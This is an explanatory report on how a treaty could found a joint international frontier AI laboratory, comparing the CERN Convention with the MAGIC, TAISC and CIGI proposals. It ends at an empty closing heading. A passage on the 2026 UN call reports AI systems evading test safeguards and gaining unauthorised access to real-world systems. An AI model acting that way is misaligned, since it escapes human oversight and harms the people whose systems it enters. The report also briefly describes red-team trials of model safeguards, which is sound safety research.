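# Draft treaty clauses for a joint international frontier AI laboratory

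## What a treaty must settle to found a laboratory

A joint international frontier AI laboratory is a proposed institution that several states would found by treaty and oversee together. They would pool money, researchers and computing power to study or build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaign groups have published such plans since 2023, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded at Geneva in the 1950s. Some of these writers want to take the riskiest work away from competing companies and put it under common control. Others want countries without a leading AI company to have a share in the technology.

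The founding clause of such a laboratory has to set out its purpose, members, organs and resources. CERN's treaty did this in twenty articles and a financial protocol, so it is a useful benchmark for the AI drafts. A few technical terms need defining first, because the drafts use them to set legal boundaries.

### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Many drafts also cover possible future AI, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive work, while superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary between drafts, and the wording matters a good deal when a clause forbids AGI or reserves it to one laboratory.

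Developers train a model by running a program that works through large amounts of data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, and the weights are easy to copy, so a treaty laboratory needs rules on who may hold them and how staff guard them.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control compute more easily than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they often need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Owners can physically keep others away from the chips, and inspectors can measure how much computing took place.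 A small number of firms dominate key steps in making the hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share.

The total compute of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, so FLOP measures the amount of work, not its speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days.

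Treaty drafters turn such totals into compute thresholds. A training run above a stated number of FLOP may require a licence, be illegal, or be reserved for the joint laboratory. A moratorium bans all training above the threshold, for a fixed or indefinite period. Thresholds measure capability only indirectly, since better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the problems for any policy that relies on compute, and a number fixed in a treaty is especially vulnerable to it.

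### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase for three rather different institutions.

One option is a shared computing facility. University groups and small firms would apply for machine time for their own research, much as visiting physicists do at CERN. The treaty would mostly cover money, access and how hours are allocated.

Another kind of laboratory is a frontier developer, which trains its own models at or beyond the level of the leading companies. It needs a capability mandate, meaning a purpose clause that requires or permits it to build more capable systems. It also needs far more compute, strong security for its model weights, and an agreed relationship with the companies already doing the same work.

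The phrase can also mean a safety laboratory, whose purpose clause (a safety mandate) limits it to research on making AI safe and controllable. Such a laboratory might train few large models itself, but it can hardly study frontier models unless someone gives it access to them.

Sastry and colleagues list collaboration on a "joint AI megaproject" as a form of allocation, by which they mean influence over which AI systems get built, when and by whom. They also list slowing or speeding AI progress as a whole, and they say they disagree among themselves about which of these options, if any, would be desirable. A draft that borrows the name CERN could still be describing any of the three institutions, so the founding clause has to specify which one.

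### The CERN Convention

In February 1952, European governments set up a council to plan the CERN laboratory. They did this through an interim agreement, a first treaty that starts an organisation before its permanent rules exist. They concluded the permanent treaty in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. Its original text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960).

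Article II defines the Organization's purpose as nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The Organization must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article also specifies two particle accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above 10 billion electronvolts and a synchro-cyclotron for energies up to about 600 million electronvolts. Any supplementary programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states.

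The military exclusion and the duty to publish are both hard to transfer to AI. The same general-purpose model can help a chemist or an attacker breaking into a network, so a ban on military work would have to cover how member governments use the laboratory's models as well as what its staff research. Publishing a frontier model's weights would give them to every state and company outside the treaty.

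The Convention gives CERN no monopoly, so members remain free to build their own accelerators. Article II requires the laboratory to co-operate with national institutes and, where its aims permit, to avoid duplicating their research. Several AI drafts instead restrict everyone except the laboratory, which demands far more of a government than a yearly subscription does.

Article III gives the states that joined or supported the 1952 planning council the right to become members. Any other state needs the members' unanimous consent. Members must make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them, but a state may withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security. That exception could remain minor in particle physics, but in AI a government could invoke it for chip designs, cyber test results or a national company's best model, which might leave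 little to share.

Each member sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote (Article V). A simple majority of the states present and voting decides ordinary business, which in the 1953 text included the budget. Major decisions, including the choice of director and the scale of contributions, require two-thirds of all members. A state loses its vote if its arrears exceed what it owes for the current and previous years combined, unless the Council excuses it.

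The Director heads the staff and takes part in Council meetings without a vote (Article VI). The Council appoints and dismisses staff on the Director's recommendation, again by two-thirds of all members, though it may delegate that power. The Director and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the members agree not to influence them. The treaty leaves the size of the staff to the Council.

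Contributions are based on national income (Article VII). The Council revises the scale every three years, using each member's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. No state has to pay more than 25 per cent of the basic programme's cost. A state that joins later also pays towards what the others have already built. Members may opt out of a supplementary programme and pay nothing for it, but they then take no part in it and generally have no vote on it.

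The first scale of contributions covered twelve states. France and the United Kingdom each paid 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70 and Greece 0.97. The three largest contributors supplied about 65 per cent of the money but held only three of the twelve votes, too few to block a two-thirds decision. Governments accepted those terms for a physics laboratory, but it is much less certain that a state supplying most of the chips for a frontier AI laboratory would accept them.

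Financial contributions mattered more in the rule on entry into force. Article XVIII required ratification by seven states, including Switzerland as the host, that together accounted for at least 75 per cent of contributions. Under the first scale of contributions, the treaty could not have entered into force if both France and the United Kingdom had stayed out. If only one of them had, every other state except Greece would have had to ratify.

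Once the Convention has been in force for seven years, a member may withdraw by written notice (Article XII). Withdrawal takes effect at the end of that financial year, or of the next one if the notice comes in the last three months. Two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. If membership falls below five, the Organization dissolves, the host state winds it up, and the remaining members divide any surplus in proportion to what they have paid. These rules work for physical assets such as buildings and magnets, but they don't cover a member that leaves with a copy of the model weights.

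Amendments to the CERN Convention need written acceptance from every member. The Council recommended a set of them in December 1967, and they took effect more than three years later, in January 1971. The revised version, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), provides for more than one laboratory, adds new machines to the list, and moves the budget to a two-thirds vote of the states present. It also replaces the fixed 25 per cent cap with a power to set a maximum for each programme, and lengthens the notice for withdrawal to the end of the following financial year. An AI treaty that named a FLOP figure in its articles, as the Convention names its machines, would be similarly slow to update, in a field that moves much faster. Its drafters could avoid this by putting the figure in an annex that a council can change by vote.

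### A checklist for the AI drafts

The Convention yields six of the seven items below. Exclusivity comes from the AI drafts themselves.

| Item | CERN Convention, 1953 | What an AI draft has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Article II | Shared computing, frontier development or safety research; military use; release of results and weights |
| Exclusivity | No provision | Whether anyone else may train models above a threshold, and who enforces the limit |
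| Membership and votes | Articles III and V | Who may join; whether votes follow states, money or compute; who has a veto |
| Staff | Article VI | How many people, who appoints them, and whom they answer to |
| Compute | Article II for machines, Article VII for money | How much, who supplies it, and on whose territory it stands |
| Start date | Article XVIII | Which ratifications bring the treaty into force, and when work begins |
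| Exit | Articles XII to XIV | Notice, expulsion, and the fate of weights, chips and staff |

The start date raises a problem that CERN's founders did not have, because they were building new machines for a field without large commercial rivals. An AI laboratory meant to lead its field must either outgrow the existing companies or take over their staff, models, chips or contracts, which is known as absorption.

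How much a gap in a draft matters depends on what kind of text it is. Draft articles are legal language that states could sign, with duties, majorities and conditions like those in the Convention. If they lack an article on withdrawal, the members would have to fall back on general treaty law. A plain-English outline describes a treaty's terms and leaves the legal wording to lawyers, so a missing definition may only mean that the work is unfinished. Institutional plans describe an organisation's budget, sites and departments, and often omit what each state would bind itself to do. It would be unfair to fault such a plan for lacking a ratification clause, and wrong to read its budget as an obligation that any government has drafted or accepted.

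### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No government appears to have publicly tabled a treaty clause for a joint frontier laboratory. At the United Nations in September 2026, leaders asked for a different type of institution, one that would inspect and convene but not run experiments or train models. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, 22 leaders cited recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, and called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

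The leaders at the launch came from twenty countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. Neither the United States nor China was on the launch list. If neither joins, a frontier laboratory would begin without the two countries whose companies lead the field. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that in the same week Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international co-operation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

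On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, made more detailed commitments in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about incidents. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for co-operation would help. The declaration does not provide for joint research staff, a common budget or pooled compute.

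The closest governments have come to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab. Seven European states and the Commission launched it on 2 December, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), and they intend to establish it as a consortium under EU law, without a new treaty.

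## The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), 2023

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a proposed international laboratory that would have a legal monopoly on advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published that October, shortly before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Member states would found the laboratory by treaty and ban everyone else from training AI above a compute threshold. The paper presents MAGIC as "one positive vision of the future". It contains no draft treaty articles and leaves aside the politics of such a ban and the legislation that would enforce it.

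Andrea Miotti was then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture. In July, Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) had urged the British government to lead the creation of a "CERN for AI" that would take research on powerful autonomous systems away from private firms. Miotti's TIME essay, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, presented the plan under the name "Multilateral AGI Consortium". *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) then restated it as advice to the summit and added several details. Miotti now runs the campaign group ControlAI and published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in June 2026.

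The plan would make MAGIC exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure, and collective. It would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI, and states would support it together and share what it produces.

### The argument for a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing a model after it has been trained, as many AI governance proposals recommend, is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They want control to begin earlier, just as governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer them. This would mean watching every large training run and being able to abort it, which they conclude requires a single centralised facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else.

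That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Conjecture had already described a way to intervene during training without a monopoly. Regulators would test a model at checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save along the way, and end the run if it failed. Inspectors could do this inside a private company.

The MAGIC paper's argument is stronger on competition, which a monopoly removes. The paper predicts that safer designs will be slower to develop and less capable, a disadvantage known as a "safety tax". A company that accepts this disadvantage may lose customers to one that does not, while a laboratory without rivals could accept it.

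### Where the ban would begin

The MAGIC paper concedes that AGI has no agreed definition. It describes MAGIC's monopoly in one place as covering research "beyond a defined capability level" and in another as covering training above a certain amount of compute. It never defines the capability level, so only the compute threshold could work as a legal boundary. A footnote suggests 10^24 FLOP, given what frontier models used at the time.

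This was a low limit even in 2023. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times the suggested cap. The MAGIC rule would therefore have prohibited OpenAI from training GPT-4 again. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25 FLOP and counts more than 30 at that scale since.

The paper's second version of the ban uses two thresholds from Conjecture's July proposal. Miotti and Wasil later renamed the thresholds and said more about what happens between them.

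| Text | Above the lower threshold | Above the upper threshold | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, July 2023 | "Frontier": a UK taskforce monitors and audits the run | "Horizon": illegal by default | None |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | "Frontier": the national government monitors and audits the run | "Horizon": illegal by default | None for this version; 10^24 FLOP for the single cap |
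| Miotti and Wasil, October 2023 | "Danger": the developer must convince a regulator that extinction risk is acceptably low | "Moratorium": illegal outside MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP for the upper threshold |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two other proposals that reserve the most advanced training for an international laboratory. One sets its limit ten times lower than MAGIC's, at 10^23 FLOP, and the other uses a judgement about tolerable risk instead of a compute figure. The paper also cites the higher thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) and a 2023 US executive order (10^26 FLOP). Those thresholds trigger duties such as reporting, however, and a government can more easily defend a high threshold for such duties than for a ban on everyone but one laboratory.

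Hausenloy and colleagues sensibly choose to limit compute because every AI system needs it, whatever its architecture, so developers cannot escape a cap by switching to a new kind of model. But that generality makes it harder to keep their promise that narrow systems, such as medical imaging and fraud detection, would be unaffected. A FLOP limit applies equally to a chatbot and to a very large model of protein structures. To keep the promise, a treaty would need to define narrow AI and exempt it, and the paper contains neither provision.

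The MAGIC paper concedes that compute may become a worse measure of capability as algorithms improve, and proposes lowering the threshold over time. This would keep the ban at the same level of capability, but would also bring more ordinary developers under the ban each year.

*Taking control* would have MAGIC choose the initial threshold and update it, although the signatories would also meet at least once a year to discuss changes. This arrangement would let the laboratory set the limits of its own monopoly, so it would be safer to give the final decision to a council of member states, as CERN's members did with major choices. Conjecture had also allowed for relaxing the ban if developers produced good evidence and credible plans for controlling and predicting their systems, whereas the MAGIC paper discusses only lowering the threshold.

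### Cloud providers, then chips

To enforce the cap, each signatory would first require cloud computing providers on its territory to block training runs above it. The authors believe this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track large runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service. Signatories would then verify one another's enforcement, which might involve inspecting data centres.

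Later engineering work supports part of this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records and similar provider data, which show which chips a customer used and for how long, as usable today. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Provider records also omit companies that run their own chips, and do not show the total size of a run split between several providers.

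The gap for privately owned chips matters most because it includes some of the developers that MAGIC is meant to stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and that OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon. Under a cloud rule, Google would therefore have to police itself, and Microsoft and Amazon would have to block customers in which they had a large financial interest. Governments would need their own inspectors inside the data centres, which is more than the paper's claim about existing monitoring suggests.

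The authors do not expect cloud rules to be enough in the long run. When they wrote, most commercial buyers could purchase advanced AI chips without anyone tracking where the chips went. Few could gather enough to train a leading model. The paper cites compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate of fewer than 100 actors, probably about 30. That number would grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful. Members would therefore build a "chip directory" and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty and to members that broke its rules. The restrictions would cover AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.

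A directory of who holds the chips would not show what the chips are computing. Monitoring that would require the chips to count their operations and report them securely. Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had it. A MAGIC treaty that took effect soon would have to rely on billing records, inspections and power readings for most of its first decade.

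Export controls are the only penalty in the paper for a member that cheats. They would hurt a country that imports its chips but do little to one that designs or manufactures them, unless the other members controlled another part of the supply chain.

### The order of research

MAGIC's purpose clause would be a capability mandate, although the proposal describes the laboratory as safety-focused. This is because its core task is to build increasingly powerful systems, "as safely as possible" and without hurry.

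Researchers would begin by experimenting on models at the level of GPT-4, modifying their designs to make them easier to interpret and to put firm limits on what the models can do. Their first goal would be a model that matches existing capabilities and is "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly expand its abilities. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

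Hausenloy and colleagues want alternatives to today's large models because developers do not understand how these models work internally and sometimes discover new abilities only after millions of people have used them. They mention two possibilities. "Cognitive emulations" would imitate human reasoning closely enough to have predictable limits. The "open agency" model would keep an AI's picture of the world separate from the parts that plan and act.

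The MAGIC paper concedes that it lacks substantial evidence for safer architectures, and that none of these designs could compete with an ordinary model given more compute. It also argues from first principles, noting that humans have human-level intelligence and have not, on their own, caused human extinction. This shows that such intelligence need not be fatal, but it gives engineers little help in building a machine that is similarly safe, and even less if the machine is smarter than its builders.

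They also see a danger in MAGIC's own discoveries. If its researchers learned to get GPT-4's performance out of a much smaller model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those in member countries. Unlike CERN's treaty, a MAGIC treaty would not require the laboratory to publish its results.

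The paper gives a different order for the laboratory's products. MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in the hope of advances against cancer and ageing. It would move on to general-purpose systems once its work was "deemed to be sufficiently safe". The paper does not explain how this fits with starting research on GPT-4-level models, which are already general. The laboratory may be meant to study general models from the outset but release only narrow ones at first. If so, a founding clause would have to state this.

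### What would count as "proven safe"

The whole research plan depends on a safety test that the paper does not define. A "provably safe" model might be one with a mathematical proof about its behaviour, or one that has satisfied a group of experts. "Deemed to be sufficiently safe" sounds more like a committee's opinion, but the paper does not specify who would sit on the committee.

*Taking control* goes a little further. MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need "compelling affirmative evidence" before building powerful systems. For companies working below the ban's threshold, Miotti and Wasil suggest evidence such as a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They describe these as illustrations and admit that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate this kind of safety.

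Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current methods for proving safety properties still cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. They include among these methods proofs about the code an AI writes and the software that contains the AI, and they think further work may make such techniques practical. Under a strict reading of its mandate, MAGIC would therefore stop at its first goal, unable to meet it. With the ban still in force outside MAGIC, the treaty would amount to an open-ended moratorium and a research institute. Some supporters might accept that, but states that joined for the promised benefits would not.

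A looser standard would let work continue but would be easier to get wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews tests that might justify relaxing a compute limit, including approval by an expert council and resistance to deliberate attack. In one attack trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none got past its protections on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have approved an unsafe system.

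Finke recommends that the members set up an organisation to propose a test within five years, rather than write one into the treaty at the start. The members would then have to agree to the test. MAGIC's drafters could do the same, which would be more honest than promising proof, but they would still have to say what the laboratory may build in the meantime.

### Staff, secrecy and site

MAGIC would choose its researchers based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. The proposal doesn't specify who would make the selection or how the conflict-of-interest rule would apply to people from the leading AI companies, who often hold shares in those companies and are among those the laboratory would most want to hire.

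Staff would undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and their work would be compartmentalised so that few people saw the whole programme. They would sign non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar AI projects after they left. The most sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would control entry.

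The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy can work. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public until the end of the war. But Soviet spies inside it passed on details of the bomb's design, and model weights would be easier to smuggle out than a bomb design and far quicker to use.

A contract can't impose a prison sentence, so each member state would have to pass a criminal law protecting MAGIC's secrets and agree to prosecute or extradite its own citizens who broke it. The non-compete clauses would matter most when a country outside the treaty wanted to hire a former MAGIC scientist, but that country's courts would have little reason to enforce them.

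The laboratory would need a neutral and secure location, and the paper suggests a country like Singapore for its technical expertise, stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. The paper concedes that putting everyone in one institution could slow research, since many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, it suggests fewer than ten linked laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would somewhat weaken security and control.

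They add that researchers can do this kind of work remotely, so they need not all move to one site. Remote work is hard to reconcile with computers that have no outside connection. The same problem affects an optional "compute bank", through which MAGIC would provide monitored computing power to outside researchers over a network. It would have to run on separate machines, well away from the most sensitive models.

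### Membership and benefits

The treaty could start with a group of supporters and powerful states such as the United States and China, but it would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could join. In TIME, Miotti gave the leading role to the United States and the United Kingdom. Each new member makes the ban more effective because companies have fewer places to move to.

The paper concedes that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. It therefore proposes that as many countries as possible join the treaty's moratorium, while only a small, vetted group works on the most advanced research. A government could then give up the right to host frontier AI development and still have none of its citizens inside the laboratory.

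In return it would receive a safer world and a share of what MAGIC produces. Scientific results cost almost nothing to share, so every member could have them. Later, if general-purpose systems earned large profits, members would divide them "equitably", but the paper gives no formula for doing so.

The early benefits may attract countries less than the authors hope. They expect companies to remain free to build narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which a company built, so a country could stay out of the treaty and still buy or download much of what MAGIC would offer in its first years. The large gains from general-purpose AI would come only after the laboratory had passed its undefined safety test. Finke raises another reason for hesitation: a successful global project could itself become powerful compared with any single member state, and governments do not usually set out to create such a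 body.

### What a treaty would still have to add

The paper's largest omission is voting. It describes no council, director or veto, and does not say how members would settle a dispute. MAGIC would have to decide whether a model is safe, when to resume after a stop and where to set the cap, and each decision would affect every AI company in the world. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept being outvoted on these decisions, and smaller states seem equally unlikely to accept a ban that those two governments could adjust between themselves.

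The MAGIC paper gives no budget, scale of contributions, staff numbers, or estimate of how much compute the laboratory itself would use.

The paper also gives no dates, but it suggests an order of events. The United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoriums, which would then become the basis for the treaty. *Taking control* turned this into a timetable. One major country would adopt a national cap and build a "kill switch", a system that lets officials quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use, and would test it in regular drills. Governments would see a treaty text six months after the November 2023 summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve. Both dates passed without a treaty. According to Miotti and Wasil, a treaty that Miotti had already drafted would establish the moratorium and prepare the way for an international organisation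 to govern AI.

Finally, Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would happen to the existing companies. They expect MAGIC to attract leading researchers because nobody else would have comparable computing power, but they propose no compensation for the companies and no transfer of their chips, contracts or model weights. Under a ban on new training runs, OpenAI would keep GPT-4 and could go on selling it. MAGIC would need a model of that level to begin its research, and would have to obtain one from a company or train its own using about 20 times the legal limit on computing power.

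## A laboratory as one organ of a wider treaty: TAISC and the Framework Convention

In one version of the MAGIC plan, the laboratory would have set the compute limit that protected its own monopoly. Two other proposals make the laboratory one of several treaty bodies and limit it as well as companies. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC, 2023) states its limits in FLOP. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would let a political council set them.

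A treaty can restrict AI training without creating a laboratory, so its drafters need a reason to add one. Scholefield and colleagues cite the policy researcher Akash Wasil and others, who argue that joint research may help attract technical experts to the institutions overseeing an agreement. Joint research could also encourage states to sign, although Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits more promising incentives.

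### TAISC's Joint AI Safety Laboratory

Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, designed TAISC as a multilateral treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty would establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL). JAISL would research AI safety and "the alignment problem", which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Although its name mentions only safety, its mandate would also include developing advanced models.

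Under TAISC, only JAISL could train models with more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including JAISL, could use more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. JAISL could therefore use up to about a fifth more compute than GPT-4's training run, while companies would be limited to less than a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

MAGIC has no such ceiling, only its undefined safety test. Members of TAISC could check the ceiling by measuring compute, without relying on the laboratory's assessment of its own work. But the ceiling would still apply if JAISL found a reliable way to control more powerful systems. Better algorithms would also make the ceiling less strict over time.

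Both problems are reasons to revise the thresholds regularly. Scholefield and colleagues cite the compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who recommend revising them as often as every couple of months. No treaty could keep to that schedule if every change needed ratification.

Scholefield and colleagues do not describe JAISL's budget, access rules or formal link to the commission. The link matters because a commission that ran the laboratory and also policed other developers would be inspecting its own work. In their own treaty proposal, national AI safety institutes would audit an international research institute's models under the same rules as a company's.

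An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for similar measures: compute thresholds, a "Compliance Commission" and a "CERN for AI Safety". Under its proposed access rule, people would use safe models through an API, which lets them send requests to a model without receiving its weights. The models' capabilities would stay "within estimated safe limits". The letter's signatories hope this would weaken the incentive to race. The rule would suit a joint laboratory, since member states could use its models without each holding a copy that might leak.

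### How a framework convention works

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most workable treaty form for AI. They define it as a treaty in which states first agree on loosely specified obligations, then fill in the details through protocols, which are further agreements attached to the convention.

The UN climate convention is the best-known example. Its members agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations and set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member states that can adopt protocols. A state can join the convention without joining its protocols. The United States ratified the convention but never the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for richer countries.

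The main danger is that states agree on something broad and never negotiate the details. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid, with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas would also list the planned protocols at the outset, set a timetable for negotiating them, and immediately create an institution for verification.

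The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is separate from the Cass-Beggs proposal. It opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of talks, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Countries outside Europe may join, but each member can decide how to apply the convention to private companies. A rule reserving the most dangerous AI for one laboratory would fail if members had that discretion.

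### The Framework Convention and its safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It is a plain-English outline with no draft articles. The convention would set an objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity) and principles, and establish a Conference of the Parties. The proposal also lists nine possible protocols, on subjects ranging from military AI to sharing the gains from higher productivity.

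The laboratory belongs to only one of these, the Protocol on AI Safety. The CIGI paper proposes negotiating that protocol early because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. It also predicts that states will agree more easily on avoiding a disaster that would hurt all of them.

Unlike Villalobos and Maas, they suggest leaving new institutions to the protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. The convention could then take effect even if the laboratory is never created.

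The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers according to their risk to global public safety.

| Tier | Assessed risk | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Anyone, subject to national rules |
| Two | Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets global standards; users need a licence too |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory, which alone may run it |
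| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safety methods reduce the risk |

Tier two licences could require outside safety tests and strong protection for model weights. Tier three, like MAGIC's monopoly, is meant to stop competitors from skimping on safety.

Tier four also applies to the laboratory, but the outline is inconsistent about exceptions to it. One suggested duty forbids states to allow a system of unacceptable risk "unless authorized to do so by the international community". Tier four has no such exception, and the "international community" is not a body that can vote. The drafters would have to delete the exception or name the organ that may grant it.

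Because the tiers are based on risk instead of compute, a large but harmless scientific model could remain in tier one even if it exceeded a FLOP limit. Regulators could also move a small model into a higher tier if it proved dangerous. Assigning tiers this way requires reliable estimates of risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the methods for making them are at an early stage. They offer nuclear power as a guide. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure records of pumps and valves, but there are no comparable records for a loss of control over advanced AI. Under the outline, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimates where scientists disagree.

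### Five bodies around one laboratory

The CIGI outline divides responsibility among five institutions, which states could create or adapt from existing ones. A council would make the political decisions, including where to draw the tiers, what the laboratory should work on and how to respond to violations. A scientific commission would assess the risk of different types of AI and advise the council. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that apply them and monitor whether states comply. An adjudicator would hear disputes between states and recommend remedies to the council.

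The laboratory would run the only computing facility permitted to train systems above the licensing ceiling. It could build and operate such a system only if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it and the potential global benefits justified it. This improves on MAGIC because the laboratory could not raise its own limit or approve its own most dangerous projects.

The laboratory would also carry out safety research for the world and provide computing resources, so it would combine all three kinds of institution that people call a "CERN for AI". The outline does not specify who could apply for computing time or how the laboratory would divide it between outside users and its own models. It also does not specify a budget, staff numbers or a site.

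The outline has no voting rule for the council either. A simple majority, a two-thirds vote and a veto for the largest AI powers would produce very different laboratories, because the council decides what the laboratory may build and which work everyone else must leave to it.

### One model's route to the laboratory

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a Canadian company has a national licence for a general-purpose model and wants to develop a more capable successor. The council has barred companies from developing any system with more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and has barred everyone from developing one whose annual chance is above one in 10,000. Both figures are invented, since the CIGI outline sets none for AI.

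The Canadian licensing body, which the agency has accredited, asks outside evaluators to test an early version of the successor. They find that it gives real help with engineering a dangerous virus, but their estimates of the risk range from one in 200,000 to one in 20,000 a year. The lower estimate would put the successor in tier two, and the company could have its licence. Under the cautious rule, the higher estimate counts, so the successor falls into tier three and the licensing body has to refuse.

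The agency can now recommend the project to the council. The council weighs the danger against possible benefits, such as faster vaccine development, and decides whether the laboratory may go ahead. If the evaluators' highest estimate had been one in 5,000, the system would have fallen into tier four, and even the laboratory would not have been allowed to go ahead.

The outline has no rule for moving the project from the company to the laboratory. The company may no longer develop or run the system, but the outline doesn't require it to hand over the early version or delete its own copy, and it provides no compensation. The laboratory might have to start again while the company kept weights that could help someone engineer a virus.

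The outline also leaves unclear who makes the final decision on a model's tier. The commission assesses types of AI, while national bodies license particular developers. If the Canadian body had accepted the lower estimate and granted the licence, the agency could have recommended enforcement and perhaps withdrawn the body's accreditation. But the outline does not let the commission or the agency overturn an individual licence, and a company could finish training while the council was still discussing it.

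### Joint research without a central laboratory

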